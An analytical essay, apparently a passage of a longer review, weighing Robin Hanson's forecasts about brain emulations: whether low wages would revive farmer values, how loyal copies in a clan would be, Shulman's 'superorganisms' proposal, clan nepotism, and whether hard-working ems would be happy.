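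Em poverty would be more pleasant than human poverty, but it would lack most of what seems to make poor people religious. Ems have no earthquakes to fear in virtual reality, although a real one could damage their hardware. They don't go hungry or fall ill. An em who loses its job can retire to a slow speed at very little cost, and Hanson expects its clan to provide the kind of financial help that Indonesian families got from their mosques. In a passage that Bet On It quotes, he also suggests that em poverty would not carry the shame of low status, because nearly everyone would be poor.

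Ems would still have some things to fear. A thief who copied an em's mind could torture the copy, and Hanson expects mind theft to cause great moral outrage. Ems might develop strict taboos about computer security, as farmers did about adultery. A clan could also shun a member, who would have no other clan to join. And if owners threatened ems with pain, as Caplan thinks they might, ems would have at least as much to fear as medieval peasants did.

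Hanson's psychological evidence for the role of fear has weakened since 2010. In *Fear Made Farmers* he relied on a review of more than 175 experiments, which reported that reminding people of death makes them defend their culture more strongly. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated one of the classic experiments in many laboratories and could not reproduce the effect, though other researchers disputed how well the project followed its own plan. Hanson also cited a 2008 study in which people who reacted more strongly to threats had more conservative views. *Conservatives and Liberals Have Similar Physiological Responses to Threats* (Bakker et al., 2020) found no such difference in larger samples.

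Even if the older studies were right, they would cause a problem for Hanson. He expects ems to be calmer than humans and less afraid of death. If fear makes people hold on to farmer values, selecting unusually fearless workers should weaken those values.

### Would successful people from rich countries change?

Under Hanson's theory, the high-income volunteers who become the first ems should have some of the strongest forager values of anyone alive. He notes that rich elites in farming societies often returned to forager-like habits in art, leisure and sex when they gathered in large numbers, as in Rome.

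These originals would become poor as adults, after many years of being rich. Hanson suggests in *My Political Hypothesis* that people who *grow up* richer tend to favour the politics of rich countries, and Inglehart argued that people form their basic values mostly before adulthood. If that's right, a surgeon's copy might resent its low wages for a century without becoming more religious. Human values change largely because new generations replace old ones, but em children would be rare, and a clan's billion members might all remember the same childhood.

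Later ems might not grow up poor either. Copies share the cost of training, so even a very expensive upbringing would add almost nothing to the cost of each worker, and the clan could choose whatever childhood produced the best workers. If that childhood included a strict religious school, many ems would remember one, but they would be devout because the clan planned it, not because they were poor.

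Competition could also bring back religion without converting anybody, because a small advantage from religion could decide who gets copied. The best person at a job might be only 3 per cent more productive than the second best. If being devout made people 5 per cent more productive, a devout runner-up would be copied instead of a secular rival who was otherwise slightly better. The secular rival would still be chosen if worship took up more time than it was worth. This seems a more plausible route to religious ems than fear, but it depends on how much religion helps with em jobs, which nobody knows.

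### Morris's alternative

The historian Ian Morris (2015), in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, also divides history into foraging, farming and industry, but he explains changing values by how societies get their energy. Foragers use about 20 megajoules per person per day, farmers up to 150, and rich industrial nations about 500. Each way of getting energy works best with particular forms of organisation, and societies whose values suit those forms outcompete the rest. Farming societies needed someone to organise large communities and projects, so people who accepted hierarchy did well. Industrial societies do better when they educate everyone and don't waste talent, so equality spread.

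In this account, modern values are not a return to forager values. For example, Morris puts the chance of dying by violence at roughly 10 per cent among foragers, 5 per cent among farmers and 0.7 per cent today. Rich people have moved even further from foragers on violence than farmers did, whereas Hanson predicted in 2010 that continued movement towards forager attitudes would mean less war and cruelty.

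If Morris is right, we could infer little about ems' values from their low wages. We would need to know which values make an em economy work best. Most ems would do office work, and the rich societies that now do most of the world's office work are fairly secular and individualistic. Em offices might need different values, but this would be because whole teams would start and retire together, not because ems earn little.

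Hanson's energy figures don't settle the question, because ems could count as poorer in energy than any human society or richer than all of them, depending on whether we measure energy per subjective day or per clock day. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 1.7 megajoules a day, and Hanson expects advanced em hardware to use much less than this at the same speed. An em would therefore use less than a tenth of a forager's energy per subjective day. But a kilo-em lives a thousand subjective days in each clock day, during which its hardware might use up to 1,700 megajoules, more than three times what a person in a rich country uses.

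In a review of the book (2015), Bayesian Investor accepted that energy and values have some connection but found the mechanism unclear and couldn't work out how to apply Morris's ideas to new situations. The reviewer also questioned Morris's claim that each age gets the thought it needs, because farming also brought widespread malnutrition, which nobody needed.

### From dreamtime to cultural drift

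Hanson returned to the dreamtime with a different emphasis in *Dreamtime Drift*, published on Overcoming Bias almost fifteen years after the original essay. He says there that he had let himself be distracted by delusions. He had noticed that the world had fewer distinct cultures and that selection among them had weakened, but he had missed that cultures were also changing faster from within, and he hadn't thought much about how painful it might be to restore that selection.

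Hanson now calls the problem cultural drift. When a thousand small societies each try new customs, the ones with harmful customs shrink or copy their neighbours. But a harmful custom can spread everywhere if most of the world shares one culture, leaving few healthy neighbours to copy. In a 2025 interview for The Generalist's *Modern Meditations*, Hanson describes this worldwide culture as a historical anomaly.

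This keeps the claim that our behaviour is maladaptive but changes the explanation. In 2010 Hanson thought wealth was moving values in a particular direction, partly because attitudes had shifted steadily the same way. He would have expected the attitudes of a society merely learning by trial and error to wander. Drift alone gives no reason to expect a steady direction either. The two explanations are compatible if wealth determines the direction in which values move and weak selection allows them to keep moving.

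If wealth is the main cause of the decline in farmer values, low wages should be enough to bring them back. If weak selection is the main cause, ems would also need many separate cultures that compete with one another. Hanson expects em culture to be more fragmented than ours, with divisions between cities, speeds and teams. But most ems would also be copies of the same thousand or so people, living in a few huge cities and trading with one another constantly. If one firm's customs wasted a tenth of the working day, it would soon lose its customers to other firms, but the same customs could last for the whole em era if every firm shared them.

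## Would copies of the same person be loyal to one another?

Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than we trust our families or even an identical twin, although a clan could have a billion members, most of whom would never meet. In the book's chapter summaries, clans raise money, accept legal liability for their members, negotiate with employers, shop together and act as political blocs.

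Suppose John the plumber floods an office. The owner can sue the John clan, which has far more money than one plumber on a near-subsistence wage. After paying, the clan will want the other Johns to work more carefully. Lenders would also rather deal with a clan. A single John has almost no collateral, but a bank can check how thousands of earlier Johns repaid their loans.

Clans would give advice too, perhaps as a voice in the member's head. A John thinking of becoming a judge could learn how it went for ten thousand Johns who tried. Most human career advice comes from people with different talents and tastes, so this would be a big improvement. Hanson thinks older copies might also arrange marriages for younger ones. He adds that clan advice may be less useful to ems whose team has an unusual culture, presumably because the clan's statistics come from Johns who work elsewhere.

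### How a clan would keep the peace

Hanson expects clans to discourage their members from arguing or competing with each other, partly by keeping them apart. He thinks members would bond better if they avoided meeting directly, and that a social setting would usually include only one em from each clan. Two copies of the same person at a dinner party would tell the same stories and might flirt with the same guest.

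A clan would also have a reputation to protect. Outsiders know all the Johns by one name, so when one cheats a customer, other customers become wary of the rest. But a shared reputation does little by itself to keep each John honest. Suppose a John can steal $100, and the scandal costs each of a million Johns $0.01 in lost wages. The clan loses $10,000, while the thief loses $0.01 and keeps the $100. The clan therefore needs rules and some way of catching members who break them.

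Human clans have had the same problem. An essay in Cato Unbound explains that in clan-ruled societies, a person's honour depends on the honour of every relative, which encourages relatives to police one another. The writer asks readers to imagine that their retirement savings or chances of a mortgage also depended on their relatives' honour. An em's finances would be tied to its clan in this way, since the clan handles them. The writer also argues that this kind of society undermines personal autonomy. An em might find it even harder than a human to leave its clan, because it would always be a copy of the same person as the other members.

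Ems probably wouldn't spend much of the day thinking of themselves as members of their clan, the group of copies made from the same person. Hanson expects them to feel secure enough in their clan to focus on identifying with their job, team and associates. *Help Me Imagine*, a thought experiment on Overcoming Bias, describes a close community of fifty to a few hundred people who work together, play tennis together and marry one another. Five years ago, someone made a hundred exact copies of the whole community and spread them around the world. Each member now has a hundred counterparts who share his memories up to that point, but his wife and friends are in his own community, where he has spent the last five years. He might well care more about the local tennis tournament than about how his counterparts are doing.

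A John might therefore trust his clan as people trust a good bank or a family doctor, and save his affection for his colleagues. The two loyalties could conflict, for example if the clan called a strike against the firm where he had worked with the same nine people for sixty years.

### Caring about a copy

One copy of John could trust another for three different reasons. He may care about the other copy as he would about a brother, expect him to reason the same way, or know that their clan punishes cheats.

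Biologists explain loyalty between relatives by kin selection. A gene that makes people help their relatives can spread if

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Relatedness is 1 for identical twins and 1/2 for fraternal twins. Identical twins should therefore help each other whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses, and fraternal twins only when the recipient gains more than twice what the helper loses. *Using Twins to Better Understand Sibling Relationships* gives this as a reason identical twins may be especially willing to invest in each other's well-being. Two copies of John have brains built by the same genes, so they count as identical twins for this purpose.

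Researchers have tested the idea with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or compete. In a standard version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both compete. If only one cooperates, he gets 0 and the other gets 5. A player earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both compete.

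Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins, aged 10 to 82, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The identical twins cooperated more often and more continuously. Loh and Elliott (1998), in *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, studied 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs in Singapore, aged seven to nine, with rewards designed to bring out different kinds of cooperation. The two groups behaved differently, but the identical twins were not more cooperative, according to *Cooperative and competitive attitudes*, a study of infant twins. Both samples are small, and the studies differ in the twins' ages and the games they played, so it's hard to say why the results conflict.

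Twins also have reasons to cooperate that are unrelated to genes. *Prosocial and self interested intra twin pair behavior*, a study of six-year-olds, mentions reciprocity as well as kin selection, since someone you help may help you later. Twins go home together after an experiment, so one who cheats the other may face consequences there.

Unlike twins, copies would have no history together when they split. Two Johns remember the same childhood, but each remembers being the only John in it, and neither has ever done the other a favour. Any affection between twins that depends on resemblance should carry over to copies, but affection that depends on years of living together would not. The twin experiments are mild evidence that two copies would get on well, but almost no evidence about whether anyone could feel that way about a billion people.

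A John who cares about his copy more than two-thirds as much as himself will cooperate whatever he expects the copy to do. Suppose he values each point the copy gets at w points of his own. If the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to him and competing is worth 5, so he cooperates if w is more than 2/3. If the copy competes, cooperating is worth 5w and competing is worth 1 + w, so he cooperates if w is more than 1/4.

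If a John cared that much about every member of a clan of a billion (w = 2/3), he should be willing to die to give each of the others a benefit worth 1.5 billionths of his life. People don't seem to add up their concern for others like this. Someone who would run into a burning house for his brother usually won't do it to save every person in his country a penny.

### Expecting a copy to think like you

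Two completely selfish Johns might still cooperate if each expects the other to reason as he does. Let q be the probability that the other John makes the same choice as you, whichever choice you make. Your expected points are then

cooperate: 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q

compete: 1q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if 3q > 5 − 4q, or q > 5/7, about 71 per cent. With a stranger who is as likely to match your choice as not, cooperating is worth an average of 1.5 points and competing is worth 3. With a copy made a minute ago, q might be 0.95, which makes cooperating worth 2.85 and competing worth 1.2.

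Identical twins seem to think alike. In one kind of experiment, twins separately answer requests such as "name a book", then answer again while trying to match each other without talking. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* compared 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age, all between 7 and 13 years old. The identical twins agreed most. *Meeting of minds*, which studied 43 identical and 34 fraternal pairs aged 12 to 59, also found that identical twins did better, as did *Twin Study of Tacit Coordination* (Niculae, Segal and Marelich, 2020).

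But nobody gains by cheating when the task is to name the same book. Shared genes seem to matter less when people have to give something up to cooperate. In *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015) asked twins how much they would contribute to a group, and estimated that genes explained relatively little of the variation in their answers. Two copies would match more often than twins, especially if they split recently, because they also share memories.

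Even if copies usually make the same choice, that might not be enough for the argument to work, because a John who cooperates must be able to expect his copy to cooperate too. Suppose 90 per cent of Johns compete, each choosing independently. Two Johns will then make the same choice 82 per cent of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. That is well above 5/7, but a John who cooperates will find the other John cooperating only 10 per cent of the time.

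Causal decision theorists reject the argument even if the copies always match. They think you should judge a choice by what it causes, and your choice can't affect what a John in another room does. If he cooperates with probability p, you can expect 3p points by cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1 by competing, so competing gets you p + 1 more points whatever p is. Your cooperation may still be good evidence that he is cooperating. Evidential decision theorists, who take such evidence into account when they choose, reply that Johns who follow their advice get 3 points each, while Johns who follow the causal theorists' advice get 1.

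Philosophers haven't settled this dispute, but a clan could avoid it by deciding before the copies split, when there is only one John. If he can bind both of his future copies, his decision causes what they do, so he should make them cooperate under both theories.

Reasoning alike is also less useful to copies when their situations differ. If one John owes another money, they face different choices, so the debtor learns little about his creditor by asking what he himself would do.

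### Making it expensive to cheat

A clan could get its members to cooperate by punishing those who compete. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine of more than 2 points for competing makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other John does. If the clan catches only half of those who compete, the fine has to be more than 4 points.

Ems who misbehave would be fairly easy to catch because they record so much of their lives. Hanson also expects them to agree to occasional simulations that they can't tell from reality at the time. An em who finds an unguarded pile of money would suspect a test and probably leave the money alone.

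Fines don't work well on a spur, a copy made for a short task, when it has ten minutes left. It has no future wages to lose, so it could do careless work or give away a secret out of spite. Its clan, the group of copies of the same person, can punish the em who made it, but this only deters a spur that cares what happens to that em. Since spurs would do most of the work, Hanson's economy seems to need them to care at least that much, however good its courts are.

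### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour much more loyalty than this. He expects it to produce superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. His abstract for an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), compares such groups to social insects and to the cells of a body.

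The economic advantage comes from copying and deleting workers who don't object. For each short job, a group could run a copy of an em saved when it was at its best, then delete that copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

The group could also improve its workers by experiment. It could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, make the next generation from those that performed best, and delete the rest to free the hardware. It could test changes to the emulation software in the same way, although most changes would probably leave the em impaired or mentally ill. Self-interested ems would prefer to escape these experiments. Some improvements might work only on the clan that discovered them, which would let that clan keep increasing its lead.

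A superorganism that developed a better worker could keep the profits. An ordinary clan would need contracts or patents to stop cheap copies from undercutting it, but members of a superorganism would refrain from making too many copies because they all want the group to prosper.

Such a group would probably break up as its members had different experiences. Shulman proposes replacing them before this happens. The group chooses a John whose loyalty it has checked with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of his software, and saves him in that state. Each copy works for a short time before a fresh copy of the saved John replaces it, so every copy starts with the same loyalties.

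According to *The Cooperative Ape*, Econlib's review of a book by Raihani, she argues that parts can form a new kind of being only if their interests are almost completely and permanently aligned. Humans don't meet this condition because we cooperate only some of the time. Fresh copies of a single saved state would come much closer to meeting it than any human group.

### Who would agree to be deleted?

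Shulman thinks some people alive today already have suitable beliefs. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers whether you would survive a teleporter destroying your body and building an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, you would, and slightly fewer thought you would die. He acknowledges that ending a spur isn't quite the same. The person who steps out of the teleporter remembers everything up to stepping in, but the John who continues after a spur ends remembers none of what the spur did.

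Other ems might believe that deletion is death and accept it anyway. A soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could continue her life's work.

So we can't infer how loyal an em is from its readiness to end. If John thinks of his spurs' work as an afternoon he won't remember, he'll let them end for any customer who pays, whereas a John who ends for the sake of his clan would presumably refuse to do it for a rival clan. Hanson's forecast requires only the first attitude, though employers who hired a John for an afternoon might not notice which one he had.

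Shulman also explains how an em with little loyalty to its copies could produce copies that are loyal to one another. Suppose John cares only about his own future selves and is about to split into two. If he cares about both equally, he would like them to care equally about each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, they get a total of 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. John would therefore use whatever training he could find to make his copies cooperate, even if he had never felt any loyalty to the other Johns.

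Finally, Shulman argues that the extra productivity would let superorganisms outbid self-concerned ems for hardware, much as a slightly better clan takes over a whole trade. Superorganisms would become most of the population unless regulation prevented it. A country that banned them might soon fall behind one that didn't.

### Hanson's reply

A LessWrong poster was mystified that Hanson kept writing about the economics of uploads without mentioning Shulman's paper, which seemed to take the same ideas to their logical conclusions. Hanson replied in October 2011, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that ems could get most of the gains from superorganisms through property rights, contracts and trade. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't yield enough food, and more efficient farmers have often displaced them without anyone having to volunteer to be replaced. Ems could also agree before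 they exist that they will start with certain resources and that their lives will end when they can no longer pay to live. Hanson accepts that this would select for people who accept such deals peacefully, but he thinks it would require much less selection than devotion to a superorganism would.

Contracts should work well for ending a spur on schedule. Whoever controls the hardware can switch it off, and even if the spur objects, it will remember having agreed. Contracts are less effective at making a spur work carefully until then, for the same reason that fines don't work.

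Getting "most" of the gains may not be enough, either. Suppose free copying and deletion make a superorganism three times as productive as an ordinary workforce, while a clan that relies on contracts is 2.9 times as productive. The superorganism is 3.4 per cent ahead, about the lead Hanson expects the best clan in a job to have over the second best, and in his model that is enough to win the work. His reply therefore succeeds only if shared values have substantial drawbacks of their own.

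Hanson thinks teams of copies have drawbacks. A group made up of short-lived copies of one central em will adapt poorly. Ems who do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they've learned into one mind. The John who is best on average may be much worse at each task than the John who specialises in it. Hanson also points out that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped human minds for loyal teams. Pushing minds further in that direction would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

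Shulman's proposal can partly avoid the problem of the single template, because it lets the clan take new snapshots after an em has learned something. The clan could save John the lawyer and John the plumber separately and make fresh copies of each. Copies of the saved lawyer would always start out agreeing with one another, but if the lawyer and the plumber split at thirty and each trained for twenty years, the two may want different things. The clan would have to test loyalty again for every trade, and again whenever a trade changed enough to require retraining.

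Hanson is right that values diverge with experience among ems who learn trades, manage others or live for decades. Shulman's point about fresh copies is a good answer for spurs, who don't live long enough to change much.

The two disagree most about scale. Hanson observes that successful systems tend to share values on small scales and much less on large ones. The parts of one brain share more values than the members of a family do, and the members of a firm share more than the citizens of a nation. He adds that people with identical values can still coordinate badly, as when two friends who want to meet wait in different cafés. He accepts that workers copied from the same highly trained em would find it easier to share values, but he sees no reason for this to extend much further.

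Superorganisms seem most plausible at roughly the size of a group such as ten million copies of one trained tax inspector. These copies could be extremely loyal to each other, while the rest of their clan relied on contracts like everyone else.

Shulman's case is stronger where no court can enforce a contract. He imagines two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of self-concerned individuals. Either could destroy the other with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. The self-concerned individuals would regard those odds as terrible. For a superorganism, losing 90 per cent of its members would be like an ordinary round of deletion, and it could use the spoils to replace them. Even a few superorganisms might therefore matter a great deal, however well contracts worked in business.

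### When copies want the same thing

Copies of the same person are each other's most likely rivals for a job, because they have the same skills and probably want the same promotion, office and spouse. Hanson's rule against competition within a clan of copies doesn't remove this problem, because someone still has to choose which copy gets the job. The clan could draw lots, preferably before the copies split. The loser would then remember agreeing to the draw, though this might not make him much less disappointed.

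Envy could be worse between copies than between strangers. An em who loses a job to his own copy can't put it down to the winner's greater talent or better parents, as people can today, and he can look up how his life would have gone if he had won. Hanson expects ems to visit other copies of themselves, or even swap places with them, and some of these visits would presumably cause envy.

Copies would also have less in common as they got older. Two Johns who split at 50 and meet at 60 have shared five-sixths of their lives, while two who split at 20 and meet at 200 have shared a tenth. Hanson says it isn't clear whether identity would fade gradually as copies become more different or break down at some point. Affection and similar reasoning should both weaken with time, but the clan's rules and shared bank account need not. An old clan might therefore depend on its institutions much more than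 a young one, and its members might reserve their warmer feelings for Johns who split off recently.

### Clan nepotism

Firms may worry more about copies who are too loyal. Hanson thinks clan nepotism would cause ems more trouble than family nepotism causes us, and that they would need strong policies to suppress it. A human manager has few relatives who want to work in his department, but an em manager might have a billion fellow copies, many of whom could do the job.

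Hanson expects clans to buy shares in the firms where their members work, which should reduce favoritism in hiring. Suppose a manager hires a member of the John clan instead of a better candidate, and this costs the firm 10 but is worth 5 to the clan. If the clan owns 20 per cent of the firm, it loses 2 on its shares and is still 3 better off. If it owns 60 per cent, it loses 6 and would rather the manager hired the better candidate. In this example, the clan's interests match the firm's only if it owns more than half of the firm, and only one clan can own that much.

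Firms could instead forbid managers to judge members of their own clan, so that a Mary would assess Johns and a John would assess Marys. But the two clans could agree to give each other good reports, and in a firm with only a few clans they would have many chances to do so. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of many firms and cities, with high costs from lobbying and policy changes. Ems might try many rules to limit this.

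Nepotism would also make it harder to trust experts, so Hanson thinks ems would rely on them less. Suppose the owner of the flooded office wants an independent plumber to say whether John was negligent. If one clan does all the plumbing, every qualified witness is a member of John's clan. They may protect him because the clan would have to pay for the damage. Even an honest witness might clear him, because both learned from the same training that the valve was fine.

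## Would hard-working ems on low wages be happy?

Hanson expects most ems to think that being an em is good, despite their long hours and low wages. His main reason is that productive people today tend to be happier than others, so employers who copied the most productive people would mostly get happy workers. He also expects ems to love their jobs and live in comfort. Ems at their peak would remember plenty of recent leisure and a long history of succeeding against the odds. Most would also remember agreeing to the work and be grateful for it.

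In *Are Workaholics Human?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he has known quite a few workaholics, many of them engineers. He thinks their lives are usually at least half as worth living as average lives, and often far more, and concludes that the arrival of ems would be "more glorious than horrifying". He set an easy standard to meet, asking only whether workaholics' lives are at least a tenth as worth living as typical ones. His evidence is also limited because the engineers he knew were probably well paid and free to change jobs.

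### Does happiness make people work better?

An employer gains by keeping plumbers cheerful only if cheerfulness makes them fix more pipes, not if good plumbers are cheerful just because their work earns them praise and money.

Most studies don't establish which is the case. The best-known meta-analysis of job satisfaction and performance, by Timothy Judge and colleagues (2001), pooled 312 samples and estimated a correlation of about 0.30. A 1985 meta-analysis estimated 0.17. At 0.30, the thousand most productive people would be about 1.6 standard deviations more satisfied with their jobs than average, and at 0.17, about 0.9. But Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2020), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, note that there is little research on what causes the correlation.

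Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015), in *Happiness and Productivity*, tested in the laboratory whether happiness raises output. They tried to cheer up some participants, then paid them all by results for doing arithmetic. In the main experiment some participants watched a comedy clip and others something neutral. In another, some got fruit, chocolate and drinks. The people who got these treats were about 12 per cent more productive. Because the treats were assigned at random, this is good evidence that they raised output. In slides on the work, Oswald and colleagues say that happier people put in more effort but didn't become more able.

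A fourth part of the research found that people who had recently suffered a bereavement or an illness in the family were less happy and less productive. This is weaker evidence that happiness itself affects productivity, because a bereaved person may also be short of sleep or busy with a funeral.

The call-centre study is closer to real work. Bellet and colleagues followed telesales workers at British Telecom for six months from July 2017. Every Thursday the workers got an email asking how happy they had felt that week, and answered by clicking one of five faces. Of the 1,793 workers invited, 1,157 answered often enough to be included in the analysis.

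Good sales may make workers happy, so the researchers needed something that changed workers' moods without otherwise affecting sales. They used the local weather and how much of it workers could see through their windows. The 11 call centres ranged from warehouses with almost no windows to buildings with a lot of glass, where workers saw much more of a week of rain and fog. The centres took calls from all over the country, so local weather should have had little effect on what customers wanted.

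A one-point rise in happiness on a scale from 0 to 10 led to about three extra sales a week, an increase of 12 per cent. Workers mostly turned more of their calls into sales, rather than taking fewer breaks or doing more overtime. The effect was negligible for routine orders, but the Wellbeing Research Centre's *How we feel matters at work* (2023) reports an effect of nearly 20 per cent for harder tasks such as negotiating a new contract.

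Happiness doesn't help with every kind of work. Bellet and colleagues cite a study by Coviello and colleagues of American call-centre workers, most of whom weren't selling anything. Those in a better mood worked more slowly. Perhaps they chatted more, which might help them make a sale but not handle billing complaints quickly.

A 12 per cent gain would be enormous for ems, because Hanson expects the best clan in a job to lead the second best by only about 3 per cent. Good moods would also be cheap to supply. An employer who shows a ten-minute comedy to a thousand human workers pays for ten thousand minutes of their time. An em could watch it once and then copy herself into a thousand spurs while she was still in a good mood. If the mood lasted an hour, it would cover the whole life of many spurs.

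These results support a slightly different claim from Hanson's. The call-centre study compared each worker's good weeks with their bad ones, and the laboratory experiments briefly changed people's moods. So there is fairly good evidence that a given em would do some kinds of work better when happy. There is much less evidence that people with cheerful temperaments are better workers, which employers would need to find before choosing happy originals.

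The workers in the call centres also weren't happy. Their most common answer was the unhappiest face, and their average was about 4 out of 10. British Telecom wanted to sell more broadband, yet it had not found it worthwhile to make its sales staff happy, or perhaps had not known how. An em firm could learn how much more easily by testing copies of the same worker, but it would still stop spending on happiness once the next improvement cost more than it brought in.

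### What would a copy keep?

Suppose John is happy because he has a cheerful temperament, a large house and a reputation as the best plumber in town. His copies would have the same temperament, but they would only remember the house, and they would lose the reputation because a million other plumbers would be just as good.

Twin studies help show how much temperament matters. Identical twins resemble each other in well-being more than fraternal twins do, and researchers typically conclude that genes account for 30 to 40 per cent of the differences between people. Much of the rest is temporary, as when someone answers a survey in a bad week. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen, who questioned twins again after several years, estimated in 1996 that genes account for close to 80 per cent of the part that lasts.

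A scan copies the effects of childhood and experience on the brain as well as those of genes, so 40 per cent is a cautious guess at how much of a person's usual happiness an em would keep. If the 1.6 standard deviations of extra job satisfaction carried over at that rate, the copies would keep about 0.6 standard deviations. They might keep none of it if the originals were satisfied only because they were successful.

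Heritability also describes only differences between people who live in roughly today's conditions, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if everyone's conditions changed at once. Height is highly heritable, yet people in many countries are much taller than their great-grandparents because they eat better. Similarly, John might be the most cheerful em in any group even if the whole group was miserable.

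### Income and standing

Surveys find that happiness rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. In *Re Re Re Pritchard on Liberal Happiness*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that this matters a lot, because quadrupling a nation's income makes about three times as much difference to happiness as going from pre-pandemic America to the worst of lockdown.

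Large surveys suggest that each doubling of income raises happiness by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. At that rate, someone whose income falls to a sixteenth of its former level would lose about one standard deviation, which would more than cancel the 0.6 that the copies kept.

But money makes people happier partly because it buys food, medicine and warm houses, and ems get the equivalent of these almost free. Bayesian Investor points out that one could just as well describe ems as rich people with very high living costs, and doubts that any objective measure would show which description is right. We therefore can't predict how happy an em would be by looking up its wage on a curve drawn from human incomes.

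Ems on low wages would still have some of the good things that usually come with money. Brookings' *Happy Peasants and Miserable Millionaires* mentions freedom, stable employment and good health as things that make people happy at any income but are easier to get in rich countries. Ems would have excellent health, and many would have steady work, since Hanson expects most teams to start and retire together. They would have less freedom, because an em who wanted a year off would have to slow down or find somebody else to pay for the hardware.

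Comfort might add less happiness than one would expect. A participant in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Nick Bostrom's book, argued that there is a limit to how much pleasure anyone can get from luxurious surroundings and freedom from hunger. A post on Econlib raises a similar puzzle about China. In the 1970s many Chinese people went hungry or had painful, untreated illnesses. Both problems have since become far rarer, but surveys don't show the Chinese becoming happier. Either relief from hunger and pain added less happiness than we would think, or something else made people less happy at the same time, or the surveys are missing something important. Hanson's view holds up only if the surveys are missing something important, or if whatever made people less happy wouldn't apply to ems.

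The second explanation may be that people compare themselves with others. Nearly all ems would earn about the same, so they would do well enough if happiness depended only on relative income. But ems copied from winners in the human world would be average in the em world. Even Olympic medallists can make unflattering comparisons. When Victoria Medvec and colleagues had people rate athletes' expressions at the 1992 Games, bronze medallists looked happier than silver medallists, probably because many of the silver medallists were thinking about gold.

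Hanson acknowledges part of this problem. In *Are Workaholics Human?* he says status and time would be the main limits on what ems could enjoy, and an em who wants something because it is scarce may well not get it. He also expects faster ems to have higher status, and speed to divide ems into clear classes. Employers can't solve this by choosing happier people to copy, because half the ems will always be below the middle of any ranking. They could choose people who don't mind ranking low, but those may not be the people who train hard enough to win medals.

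### The most productive mood

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expects that an em's mood will be easy to adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. Its happiness would then depend very little on its wage or surroundings, because its owner would choose whichever mood made it work best. The blog Qualia Computing reprints the passage as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*

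Selection would have the same effect even if nobody could adjust moods directly. Employers compare how much work copies do and have no commercial reason to care how the copies feel. Suppose a bookkeeper produces 1.03 units an hour when she is anxious about mistakes and 1.00 when she is cheerful. Among human bookkeepers this would hardly matter. In a market where a 3 per cent lead wins all the work, almost every bookkeeper would be anxious, or cheerful if the numbers were reversed. The happiness of a billion ems could therefore depend on an effect too small for most studies of human workers to detect.

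Bostrom doesn't claim to know which mood would make workers most productive. He suggests that joyful people may be more prone to creative leaps and flights of fancy, which most employers might not want. A sullen or anxious determination to avoid mistakes might, he suggests, be better for most jobs. But if joyful eagerness is the most productive state, he thinks the em economy could be close to paradise.

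According to Bellet and colleagues, experiments have found that a good mood makes people think more flexibly and creatively, cooperate better and let their minds wander less. Flexible, creative thinking helps with new or complicated problems but is less useful for following instructions, so how much a good mood would help ems work depends partly on how routine their work is. Hanson says that employers who want workers to be creative, think carefully or persuade others mostly avoid threats of pain, and good moods seem likely to help in the same jobs. But he also expects innovation to matter less to the em economy than to ours. A firm could train one em to do a task very well and then have a million spurs repeat it, which sounds more like following instructions than solving new problems.

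Some high achievers seem to be driven by fear of failure. The correlation between calm and performance is weak enough that about one in five originals would still be more neurotic than the average human, and copying would preserve their fears. Today, a writer who does her best work the night before a deadline can relax once she hands it in. If her employer saved a copy of her at nine o'clock on such a night and started every spur from it, her copies would spend nearly all their lives on the night before a deadline.

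Hanson would probably reply that anxious people burn out and are unpleasant to work with. This is a reasonable answer for ems who work for years on the same team, but it doesn't apply to the writer's spurs, who end or retire before they have time to burn out.

Ems could protect some of their happiness if they had money to spare. With a wage 10 per cent above subsistence, a clan could give up 3 per cent to stay cheerful, much as some people now take a lower salary for a job they enjoy. This works only if the clan chooses its members' moods. Bostrom assumes that the owners of capital would choose them, and these owners would have no reason to give up the 3 per cent.

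That humans are mostly happy now doesn't settle the matter either. Bostrom reports that people around the world rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and that their net mood is about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. He suggests that our ancestors may have evolved to be cheerful partly because cheerful people looked healthy and well liked, which made them more popular. Ems whose clans already publish their track records might gain much less from looking cheerful, even if moderate happiness also helps people function. People are also much less happy at work than these averages suggest. Bellet and colleagues cite research that found work to be one of the unhappiest things people do in countries like Britain and the United States.

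### Saying one is happy, feeling happy and having a life worth living

An em might say in a survey that it is content even if it doesn't feel happy for most of the day. Neither saying it is content nor feeling happy is necessary or sufficient for its life to be worth living. Someone caring for a dying parent may feel miserable for months and still think those months among the most worthwhile of her life.

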